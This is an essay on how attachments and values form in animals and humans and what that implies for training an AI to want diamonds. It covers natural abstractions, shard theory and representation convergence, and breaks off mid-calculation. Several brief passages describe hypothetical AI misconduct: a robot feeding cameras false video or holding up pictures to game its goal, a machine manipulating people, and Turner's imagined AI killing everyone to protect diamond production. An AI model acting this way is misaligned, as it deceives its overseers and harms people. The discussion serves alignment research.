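A chick will also imprint on a rotating red box lit from inside. Researchers put the chick near the box, then let it choose between the box and a blue cylinder it has never seen. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach that goes towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means a complete one. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews experiments in which 15 minutes with the box produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour produced about the same score, but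 the preference weakened less when the chick later spent time with the other object. Sleep also affected the preference. Chicks that could rest a few hours after training averaged about 85, compared with 56 for chicks whose rest the experimenters kept disturbing.

The box doesn't have to supply food or warmth. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) explains that a chick learns an object's features simply by being exposed to it. Seeing the object may be a reward in itself. In 1969 Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found that day-old chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal that switched on a conspicuous light.

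Chicks have some preferences before they learn anything. Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues found that chicks with no experience of hens are drawn to a stuffed jungle fowl, provided someone has handled the chicks or mildly disturbed them in some other way. They are drawn mainly to the head and neck, and the preference is crude enough that a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, also attracts them. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* adds that chicks prefer red things and things that move by themselves.

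Horn and Johnson concluded that an inborn preference gets the chick to approach something roughly like an animal, and that the chick then learns that individual's features through imprinting. The two processes seem to depend on different mechanisms, since a nerve poison that impairs imprinting leaves the inborn preference intact. Imprinting also requires a small region of the forebrain. Chicks that spent four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl could tell it from another with similar plumage, but not if this region had been removed beforehand.

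To learn to recognize an individual, a chick also has to treat different views as views of the same thing. Experimenters showed chicks two views of a model hen, alternating them quickly for some chicks and slowly for others. The chicks that saw the quick alternation later took longer to learn to tell the two views apart, presumably because they had grouped them together. Views that appear in quick succession usually do belong to one hen, so a chick can use timing to group them without knowing anything about hens.

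In one experiment, chicks came to prefer something they had never seen. Researchers stimulated the forebrain region with electrical pulses for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second. The chicks later approached whichever light flashed at the same rate as the pulses they had received.

Hatchlings outside laboratories rarely make such mistakes, because the first large moving thing they meet is nearly always their mother. Imprinting therefore depends on the chick's surroundings to pick out the right hen.

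### Newborns and faces

Johnson and the psychologist John Morton proposed a similar account of how babies learn faces. They called the inborn attraction to face-like patterns Conspec and the later learning of particular faces Conlern. In experiments they and their colleagues published in 1991, babies less than about an hour old turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow one with the same features scrambled.

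Conspec may be even cruder than a face detector, since Chiara Turati, Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns that merely have more elements in the upper half. Early learning is also crude. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues reported in 1995 that four-day-old babies looked longer at their mother than at a stranger, but not when both women wore headscarves. The babies had apparently learned their mother's hairline, or the outline of her head, as a proxy for her. Children soon learn to recognise their mothers even when a hat covers the hairline.

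### Living together as a sign of kinship

Children also grow attached to their brothers and sisters. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that a child could not learn which signs indicate a sibling, because she would already need to know who her siblings were to check whether a sign was reliable. They therefore think that natural selection built in two signs that were reliable among our ancestors. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, and the other is the number of years you live with another child while growing up. Only older siblings can see their mother caring for the newborn, so younger ones have to rely on the years spent living together.

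Lieberman and her colleagues tested this by giving questionnaires to more than 600 people. In the altruism study, 154 young people reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Among people who lacked the sign of having seen their mother with the newborn, those who had lived with a sibling for longer were more generous to that sibling. The table shows the correlations with generosity for older siblings, who could have had both signs.

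| Sign | Correlation with generosity | After allowing for the other sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mother caring for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Years of living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Once older siblings had seen their mother with the baby, the number of years they spent living together seemed to make almost no further difference. The effects are real but modest. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in generosity.

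The same signs predicted people's disgust at the idea of sex with a sibling and how strongly they condemned incest between other people. Only years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted condemnation. If the link existed because more traditional families both keep their children together and teach them to condemn incest, years with a sibling of either sex should have predicted it.

Nobody observed these people as children, so the researchers assumed that a participant had seen her mother with a newborn sibling if she had lived with that sibling since its birth and was certain they had the same mother. This measure therefore partly reflects what people believe about their families. The evidence about shared years is less affected by this problem, because the years siblings had lived together predicted generosity and aversion even towards those whom people believed to be adopted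 or step-siblings. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also reports that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does.

Unrelated children who grow up together should therefore treat one another somewhat like siblings. Children in Israeli kibbutzim once slept, ate and played together in groups of about the same age. Joseph Shepher found that only about 14 of nearly 3,000 marriages joined members of the same group. In Taiwan, some families used to adopt a small girl and raise her as their son's future wife. Arthur Wolf found that such couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. The kibbutz evidence is disputed. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim, few described any aversion to their peers, and some had been attracted to them.

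A woman who loves her adopted brother is attached to a real boy she grew up with, and a DNA test would probably not end that attachment. If the attachment mechanism evolved to find genetic relatives, her brother is the wrong kind of person, but she is not mistaken about whom she loves. So the mechanism can attach people firmly to particular individuals even if it is unreliable at finding the kind of person it evolved to find.

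### Pair bonds in voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that usually stay with one mate. To test for a bond, researchers tether a vole's partner at one end of a three-chamber enclosure and a stranger at the other, and time how long the vole huddles with each. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* contrasts prairie voles with meadow voles, which don't form such bonds and spend little time with either animal. According to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, a male prairie vole prefers his partner after they have lived together for 24 hours. The preference lasts through at least two weeks of separation, though it is weaker after four weeks. Females can bond in six hours.

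The usual explanation is that mating and close contact release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning, in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. Oxytocin and vasopressin, two hormones that affect social behaviour, act there and in connected regions. The vole learns to associate the reward with its partner's individual smell.

Researchers can produce a bond by acting on this system. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* describes experiments in which a drug that activated one type of dopamine receptor, D2, made male voles prefer the females they were with, even without mating. Activating another type, D1, prevented the bond. Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to give male meadow voles extra vasopressin receptors, and the males began to prefer their partners. *Oxytocin and vasopressin* notes that blocking D2 receptors cancelled this effect.

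None of these treatments specified which female to prefer. The male bonded with whichever female was present, much as a chick imprints on whatever is in front of it. This resembles the baptism that first gives a thing its name in Kripke's account. Circumstances determine which individual the animal attaches to, and its memory of her smell or appearance keeps the attachment on her afterwards.

Oxytocin is less essential to bonding than biologists once thought, because voles without working oxytocin receptors still come to prefer their partners, only more slowly. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens of 37 voles, about half of which lacked the receptors. Females without them showed less interest in an unfamiliar male at first, but once they had bonded with him, their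 brains responded to him much as normal females' brains did. Bonds can apparently form in more than one way, which makes bonding more robust but also makes it harder to identify the one ingredient an engineer would need to copy.

### A face without the feeling

In all these cases, an animal recognises another and is drawn to it. A rare condition called Capgras delusion suggests that recognition and feeling are separate in the human brain. People with the delusion recognise a relative's face but insist that the person is an impostor. Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe a British teacher who believed, after a car crash, that his wife had died in it and that a double was living with him.

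Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young predicted in 1990 that people with Capgras delusion would lack a normal bodily response to familiar faces. When most people see a face they know, the sweat ducts in their hands fill slightly, and their skin conducts electricity a little better. Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested five people with the delusion, five psychiatric patients on similar medication and five members of the public. The two comparison groups responded more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the people with the delusion did not. They responded normally to loud tones, so they didn't lack bodily reactions in general.

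Some people with prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, show the reverse pattern. They can't say whose face they are looking at, but their skin still responds more to faces they once knew.

*Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who took his parents for impostors after a head injury. He thought his real father might have hired the supposed impostor to look after him. In three sessions, his skin response did not differ reliably between familiar and unfamiliar faces. In six students, the average response to familiar faces was two to ten times as large as the response to strangers. Each of DS's sessions included at most seven familiar faces, so the test could have missed a small difference.

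DS accepted his parents as genuine when he spoke to them on the telephone, so he evidently hadn't forgotten them or stopped caring about them. His brain seems to have linked faces and voices to feelings separately, and only the link from faces was damaged. When his father once announced that he was the real father and had sent the impostor away to China, DS accepted this for about a week.

A missing bodily response probably isn't enough to cause the delusion. Daniel Tranel and colleagues found that people with damage to a lower part of the frontal lobes also lack the extra response to familiar faces, yet don't think their relatives are impostors. *What is Capgras delusion* therefore proposes that the missing response gives the patient the idea of an impostor, and that some further impairment keeps the patient from rejecting it. The missing response also doesn't explain every case. *Cognitive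 neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) reports 34 cases from London medical records. In seven, the supposed impostors included people other than relatives or partners, such as health workers and, for one patient, the population of Great Britain. Nobody expects a warm feeling on seeing a stranger, so its absence can't explain why a stranger seems to be a double.

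The teacher still cared about his wife, since her supposed death distressed him, but he no longer directed that concern at the woman in his house, who really was his wife. He had probably relied, without noticing, on a feeling of familiarity to tell that she was there. When that feeling stopped, he could no longer tell that she was the person he cared about.

### Two theories of how values form

Turner and Pope's shard theory offers a general account of how such attachments begin, in which reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates her reward circuits, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. Those thoughts then come to mind more easily when the friend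 is nearby. After enough smiles, the strengthened thoughts form a friendship shard.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes sugar. At first, reward strengthens only her tendency to grab a juice pouch she can see. As her world model improves, she starts to turn round for a pouch she remembers, and later she asks her father to buy one. By then, the shard favours plans that her world model predicts will lead to juice. It doesn't favour plans just because they would lead to reward, since she had no thoughts about reward during the early learning.

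The account explains why people with similar inborn rewards come to love different things. It is less specific about which rewards turn a pleasant companion into someone you would grieve for. It is also unclear which of the thoughts before a reward the brain will strengthen most. For example, a friend's smile may follow thoughts about her sofa and her coffee as well as thoughts about her.

Steven Byrnes focuses more on where social rewards come from. He divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex and begins with almost no knowledge of the world, and an inborn steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering system trains the learning system with rewards and other signals. But social instincts seem to depend on facts such as "my friend admires me", and the concepts of friend and admiration are unlabelled patterns somewhere in the learning system.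 Byrnes calls this form of information inaccessibility the symbol grounding problem for human social instincts, and he thinks humans evolved a way around it.

He suggests roughly the following steps.

1. Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a touch.
2. Part of the learning system learns to predict these detectors' signals from whatever the child is thinking. It then becomes active when she merely thinks about someone, so the steering system receives a sign that a person is on her mind.
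3. Other parts learn to predict her own bodily states, such as pain. She uses much the same concept of pain for her brother's cut knee as for her own, so thinking about his knee weakly activates the prediction of pain.
4. The steering system can now respond to a combination of signals. If a person is on her mind and the predicted pain isn't hers, it can make the thought unpleasant and reward her when she thinks of him feeling better.

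The chick fits the first part of this scheme, since an inborn detector for heads and necks guides what it learns. But Byrnes presents the human version as a hypothesis, and nobody has found the whole circuit. The sign in step 2 shows only that the child is thinking about *somebody*. Something else must explain why she minds more about her brother's knee than a stranger's, perhaps the years they have lived together.

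Shard theory and Byrnes's account are largely compatible, and Pope and Turner drew on his work, but the two theories have rather different implications for an engineer. If ordinary rewards such as sweetness and warmth are enough to produce love, she could start with very simple rewards. If Byrnes is right, some of the most important rewards depend on what the learner is thinking, and she would have to build the circuits that respond to those thoughts.

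### A caregiver and a blanket

Both theories need some rule for dividing the credit for a reward among the things that came before it. Psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a simple one in 1972. Suppose a baby receives an amount of comfort λ, and let V be the amount that each cue leads her to expect. After each occasion, the value of every cue i that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ (λ − ΣV),

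where ΣV is the total for all the cues present and αᵢ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, or how far the comfort exceeded what she expected. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like this error, firing at unexpected juice but not at juice that the monkey had learned to expect.

Suppose a baby's caregiver always brings the same blanket when comforting her. Let the comfort have a value of 1, and let the learning rate be 0.2 for both cues, the caregiver and the blanket. The first time, the baby expects nothing, so the error is 1 and each cue gains 0.2. The second time, she expects 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and each cue gains 0.12. The values approach 0.5 each, where together they predict the comfort perfectly and learning stops. Now suppose the caregiver sometimes comforts her without the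 blanket, and the blanket sometimes lies in the cot when no comfort comes.

| Experience so far | Caregiver's value | Blanket's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One occasion together | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two together | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ten together | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Then five of each alone | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Then five more of each alone | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Only occasions when the baby encountered one without the other could have moved the value from the blanket to the caregiver, however many more times the two appeared together. Such occasions are common, since blankets go in the wash and caregivers pick babies up without them. Even if the baby had noticed the caregiver more, with learning rates of 0.3 for the caregiver and 0.1 for the blanket, the values would have settled at 0.75 and 0.25, leaving the blanket with a share.

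The order of events matters too. If the caregiver already had a value of 1 when the blanket first appeared, there would be no prediction error and the blanket would gain no value. Leon Kamin had found this effect in rats in the 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light that he later added to the noise.

Real blankets are also soft, and softness is probably a reward in itself. Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth mother for most of the day, even when only the wire one gave milk. If a blanket alone gives a baby a comfort of 0.3, its value will fall only to 0.3, which may be part of why so many children keep their blankets.

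The rule works here only because the example began with "caregiver" as a single cue. A baby senses a changing face, a voice, a smell and a hairline. She needs a concept of one person with all of these before the value can belong to that person. The rule doesn't explain how she forms this concept, though the chicks that grouped views by their timing suggest part of the answer. DS's telephone calls suggest that even an adult's feelings may remain partly tied to separate cues.

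A value of 0.95 also tells us only that the child expects comfort from her caregiver. It doesn't imply that she would mind if her caregiver were cold or frightened somewhere else. A child who cared about her caregiver only as a source of comfort could have the same numerical values as one who loved her.

Prairie voles may show a rudimentary concern for another's sake. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of voles and gave one vole in each pair mild electric shocks out of the other's sight. After the pair was reunited, the other vole groomed the shocked one more than it did after a harmless separation. Voles did this for mates and other familiar animals but not for strangers. The groomer may have been calming itself, however, since its own stress hormones had risen to match its companion's.

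In Byrnes's account, both descriptions could be true. The child feels better when she thinks her brother's knee has stopped hurting, so she has a reason to fetch a plaster. She can't get the same relief by deciding to believe the knee is fine while he is crying in front of her, because her beliefs come mostly from predicting what she will see and hear, not from reward. But she can leave the room, just as adults sometimes put off visiting a dying friend because they can't bear to see him, though they know he would like them to come.

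## Would a different kind of mind pick out the same objects?

The baby whose caregiver always brought a blanket could come to prefer the caregiver only because the baby already treated the two as separate things. Human brains divide the world into people, blankets and stones, but an artificial learner might divide it differently. The rewards that lead a child to love her mother might then attach the machine to something people have no word for. So Turner and Pope's fourth premise, that human learning is a useful guide to training AI, is much better supported if machines come to have concepts like ours.

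### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects that a different kind of mind would pick out the same objects. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind would come to use roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. These concepts, or abstractions, are summaries that keep what is useful for prediction and drop the rest.

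A litre of air, for example, contains about 25 billion trillion molecules. An exact description would need six numbers for each one, three for its position and three for its velocity. But nearly all of those numbers are useless to someone who measures the air at one end of a sealed box and wants to predict the air at the other end a minute later. Each molecule collides billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies any small error in the measurement of its path. The temperature, pressure and volume remain useful. A Martian would have to deal with the same collisions, so it would benefit from using temperature too.

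Diamonds are even easier to summarise. A one-carat stone has about ten billion trillion atoms, but they hold one another in place, so you can work out roughly where they all are from three numbers for the stone's position, three for its orientation and a description of its shape. A mind that wanted to catch the stone, cut it or avoid it could use the same summary.

### What Wentworth and Lorell proved

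In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. A latent is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses flu to explain a cough and a fever.

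Let the two parts, x₁ and x₂, be separate chunks of gas in a box, and let Alice's latent λ be the temperature. This temperature has two important properties.

- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the temperature, examining one chunk tells her nothing more about the other: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
- **Redundancy.** Alice can work out the temperature from either chunk alone: λ = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂).

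Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent. Bob's latent may be very strange, but they assume it also has the first property, meaning it accounts for everything that connects the two chunks. The theorem then implies that anyone who knew Bob's latent could calculate Alice's. Each chunk reveals the temperature, so the chunks have it in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain the temperature in some form.

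They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each chunk alone is enough to determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

Real objects usually meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem allows for error. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches usually agree on whether heads is in the majority, but they may disagree if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew only the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

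This result bears on utility rebinding, the step for which Arbital had no candidate formula. Any chip of a diamond is enough to tell what the whole stone is made of, so the material is roughly a natural latent across the chips. If a new physics makes the same predictions about them as the old one and explains why the chips behave alike, someone could calculate the material from the new theory's terms, even if none of those terms is a 6-record. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents this way so that their concepts still apply under future theories.

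But if Bob's latent is a complete description of one chunk, he may never have calculated the chunk's temperature, so the theorem doesn't show that he has the concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect many minds to form such concepts anyway, because a mind with limited capacity has reason to keep the smallest summary sufficient for its purposes. This argument is informal and not part of the proof.

Programmers would also have to choose which parts of the world to compare. Chips of one stone share a location and a temperature as well as a material. Stones from different mines share the material but not the location, so comparing them would isolate the material better.

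A comment on *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*, a 2024 conversation between Wentworth and Martín Soto, applies the idea to a species of tree. The species' typical genome is a natural latent, because you can learn it from a moderate sample of the trees, and once you know it, the trees are roughly independent of one another. People could tell that something made the trees alike long before anyone could read DNA, just as they could want diamonds before Tennant's discovery.

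### Would a more powerful mind need our concepts?

Before a coin toss, most people can say only that heads has a 50% chance. Someone who measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb, and could calculate its flight quickly enough, would know which side would land up and have no use for the 50% estimate. Coin tosses can be predictable in practice, since the statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues had a machine built that tosses a coin so consistently that it always lands the same way up. Perhaps temperature and diamonds are also concepts that are convenient for minds with limited computing power, and a mind with far more would prefer other concepts.

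The theorem on natural latents doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when both agents make the same predictions, and the woman with the measurements predicts the toss better than anyone else.

In *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*, Soto made a similar point about gases. He imagined a mind that cares only about where one particular molecule will be, and thought it would have no use for pressure. Wentworth replied that unless such a mind started with extremely precise measurements, it couldn't predict the molecule's later position any better than it could from the pressure, volume and temperature. Soto concluded that which concepts are natural depends on what a mind can observe.

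Soto seems right in principle, but a rough calculation shows why gases are much harder to predict than coins. A small error in an air molecule's direction grows about a hundredfold at each collision, and the molecule collides about ten times in two billionths of a second, so in that time the error grows by a factor of about 10²⁰. A tossed coin touches nothing but air until it lands, so errors grow slowly and ordinary instruments can measure its motion well enough to predict the result. A far more capable mind might stop treating coin tosses as random, but it is hard to imagine one that could track every molecule of air in a room for even a second.

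Diamonds also seem to be objects that a different kind of mind would pick out. Even a mind that knew where every atom was would find ten billion trillion of them moving together, and treating them as one thing would still be the way to predict their motion with the least computation. A defender of Wentworth's hypothesis made the same argument about abstractions in general in a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, saying that a mind could do without them but would need vastly more computation.

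We explain a friend's behaviour by her moods and wishes partly because we can't calculate what her brain cells will do. A mind that could calculate this might have less use for the concept of what she wants, which is one of the concepts people would most like a powerful AI to have.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that more capable AI systems will keep everyday perceptual concepts, such as dogs and chairs, but replace many theoretical ones. The essay points out that our fundamental physics is nothing like the ancient Greeks', while our concept of a dog has hardly changed. However, it assumes that the AI has already learned to pick out the right things. Diamond also doesn't fit neatly into either group, because "clear, sparkling stone" is a perceptual concept while Yudkowsky's definition in terms of carbon bonds is theoretical.

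### Would a mind with other goals need them?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the concepts a mind forms depend on its goals and senses as well as its computing power. It gives the example of two programs that can each switch squares between black and white on a six-by-six grid. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the rim. Both programs have to be short, so neither can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares. The first would presumably form the concepts "top" and "bottom", and the second "middle" and "rim", even though both have the same world, senses and limits.

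The defender replied that narrow agents like these use only some of the natural abstractions in their environment, and that agents capable of a wide range of tasks should converge. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful once their science was good enough. He accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if capable agents with different goals didn't converge, which is a fair test, but not one that can be run with small programs on a grid.

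### A definition that doesn't depend on the machine

Q Home (2025) argues in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that human concepts would be simple enough to define for a machine even if the hypothesis is false and the machine's concepts turn out very different from ours. The principle is that people, by default, care only about things they could in principle easily comprehend or influence. Anything too hard for our ancestors to grasp could not have become one of their values, and new values grow out of old ones. The things people care about therefore can't be arbitrarily complicated, even though the laws of physics may be.

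Q Home would apply the principle by ranking everything an agent might track by how easily people can follow or affect it. A green ball is easy to follow if it moves slowly and smoothly, doesn't jump from place to place and doesn't have countless parts. For diamonds, the principle gives the following order.

| Thing | How likely people are to care about it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Images of diamonds | Most likely | Easy to follow and affect |
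| The clouds of atoms we call diamonds | Most likely | Easy to follow and affect |
| Single atoms in diamonds | Less likely | Too small to handle |
| Single photons bouncing off diamonds | Even less likely | Too fast |
| Quantum entanglements between diamonds and other objects | Least likely | Too unlike everyday things |

The machine would then build its world model in stages. It would first look for the best model that uses only the easiest things, then for a better one that also uses slightly harder things, and so on. An early model might contain diamond-shaped patches that move smoothly across the camera's view. A later one might contain solid stones that still exist when hidden behind a screen, much as infants seem to expect, and an even later one might contain atoms. At each new stage, the machine would find whatever in the new model corresponds most closely to the diamond in the previous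 one and transfer its goal to that. Q Home expects each step to be small enough for the machine to find the match automatically.

The procedure is attractive because it replaces one large ontological shift with many small ones. But the table doesn't separate diamonds from pictures of diamonds, the distinction that caused trouble for the agent with the camera. The ranking rules out photons and entanglements, which nobody was likely to confuse with diamonds.

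Q Home compares the search for the right variables to a way of cheating at video games, which runs into the same difficulty. To get unlimited lives, a player has to find where the game's memory stores the number of lives. She loses a life and discards every stored number that didn't fall, then gains a life and discards every number that didn't rise. If the memory holds a million numbers and each step removes nine-tenths of the irrelevant ones, six steps leave about one irrelevant number. But as *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* points out, the player often ends up with at least two candidates, the true number of lives and the number displayed on the screen, which both pass every test because they always change together in normal play.

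The player can tell them apart by interfering with the game. If she has three lives, changes one of the numbers to 99 and still loses after three deaths, that number is only the one displayed on the screen. To choose the right number, she needs to know that she wants to keep playing, not just to see a large number. She used the filter to get a short list, but she needs her own goal to choose from it.

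Q Home's partial answer is to restrict the machine to simple actions. A robot that collects stones in view of several cameras could cheat by feeding them false video, but the restriction would block this because hacking a camera involves things that are much harder to comprehend than picking up stones. It would not obviously block holding up a picture of a hundred diamonds, since moving a picture is as simple as moving a stone. Q Home might reply that a goal so easily satisfied was badly chosen, because the claim assumes that designers pick the goal with at least minimal competence. But the designers would then have to notice the problem themselves.

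One commenter doubted that people and machines share a single scale of simplicity. Pink paint seems simple because shops sell it, but a machine starting from nothing might find it easier to manipulate people into seeing pink than to recreate the paint industry. Q Home replied that there are many scales, and designers could start from properties that are definitely easy for people. Another commenter objected that people improved their food for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of taste. Q Home replied that comprehending a thing only requires knowing how it normally behaves, so a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that makes up his spear. This answers the objection but weakens the principle, because if people can comprehend a cloud of atoms without any idea of atoms, the principle rules out much less than it first seemed to.

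Q Home acknowledges that the principle still needs a precise mathematical form and that the proposal assumes a machine that builds its concepts in a specially designed language. Today's AI systems are trained neural networks, and Q Home doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to them.

### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth's hypothesis is easier to test on neural networks because researchers can compare the representations that different networks learn. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers. If it treats two pictures as similar, their lists are close together.

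In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. One of their tests used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of the two sets matched. Chance would produce a match of about 1%. More capable language models matched the image networks better, but the best scores were only about 16%. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

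In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Networks that use longer lists of numbers can look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and larger networks have more layers to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained. The table shows the correlation between each of three similarity measures and the language models' ability across 204 pairs of networks, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

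| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern of similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable networks therefore seem to match each other better in which things they represent as most alike. The evidence that they match in how they arrange everything overall is much weaker.

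Overall convergence may not be as weak as the table suggests. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting for picking the best match among many layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the match's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

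Shi and colleagues also examined a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap between different networks' nearest neighbours collapses in larger collections of pictures. This happens partly because the test becomes harder. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a diamond ring might include necklaces and watches, while among a million they might all be diamond rings. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several tests. Different networks may therefore group rings with other jewellery but differ in which rings they place closest together.

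*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for agreement on a larger scale by joining all the samples into one tree with the shortest possible links. Image and language networks shared some of these links. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the shared links joined a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the earlier result.

Some of the similarity may come from how the networks are built rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained connections had a similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The score was CKA, one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so the exact gap may not mean much. Still, networks with the same general design can evidently resemble one another before any training.

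*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that it is also unclear what the networks are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures don't show that two networks represent the same thing. Suppose two networks both place photographs of cubic zirconia among photographs of diamonds. Their groupings would match perfectly, but this wouldn't show that either network could represent diamond rather than "diamond or cubic zirconia".

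These networks also all learned from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about which objects would be picked out by an alien, or by a machine trained only on measurements of single atoms. An engineer may not need such general evidence, because an AI trained on human pictures and writing will probably learn many human concepts whether or not they are natural for every mind. Photographs alone would give it little reason to separate diamond from cubic zirconia, but jewellers' writing would give it more, because jewellers have tested the stones.

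## Could an AI be trained to want diamonds the way people come to want them?

An AI that has learned the concept of a diamond may still not want diamonds. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022), Turner described how further training could make it want them. He followed one imaginary AI from its first training data to the point where it controls its own development. He expected many of the details to be wrong, but he wanted to see whether anything would block such a plan in principle, even if the trainers used only simple rewards and well-chosen examples.

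Turner picked diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. In the story, the AI eventually kills everyone to protect its diamond production. Turner counts this as a success for the exercise because he was only asking whether the AI would end up pursuing real diamonds. It has to make a lot of them, but not as many as possible.

### Learning what a diamond is

Training begins with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, such as the next word of a sentence. Nobody rewards it for pursuing anything yet. The data contain more examples of diamonds than usual, which makes the network more likely to form the concept. Turner thinks children learn most of what they know about the world in a similar way, by predicting what they will see and hear. This stage depends on diamond being a natural abstraction, or at least on human data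 containing enough clues to the concept.

The network then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulated environments. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them, so the network will predict their movements better if it represents what they want. Children also copy adults, but they already have desires of their own when they do. Turner assumes that skills learned in a simulation will carry over to a real robot.

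### Diamonds and decoys

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised actions less likely. The trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds. It already does this sometimes because of the imitation stage, so there is some behaviour to strengthen. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be a simple rule of moving towards a diamond if one is nearby. This rule is the start of a diamond shard, much as grabbing a visible juice pouch was the start of the baby's juice shard.

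But a robot that approached anything shiny would earn the same rewards, just as the blanket at first gained as much value as the caregiver. To prevent this, Turner proposes replacing the diamond with other objects and penalising the robot for approaching them. The table shows some of his decoys and what the robot would do under four possible rules.

| Object | Effect of approaching | "Go to diamonds" | "Go to gems" | "Go to shiny things" | "Go to objects" |
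|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Reward | Approach | Approach | Approach | Approach |
| Sapphire | Penalty | Stay away | Approach | Approach | Approach |
| Shiny white object | Penalty | Stay away | Stay away | Approach | Approach |
| Five chairs | Penalty | Stay away | Stay away | Stay away | Approach |

A simplified calculation shows how the decoys work. Suppose the robot's tendency to approach depends on two features, "diamond" and "shiny", and it starts with a 50% chance of approaching anything. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, each approach changes the weight of every feature i that is present by

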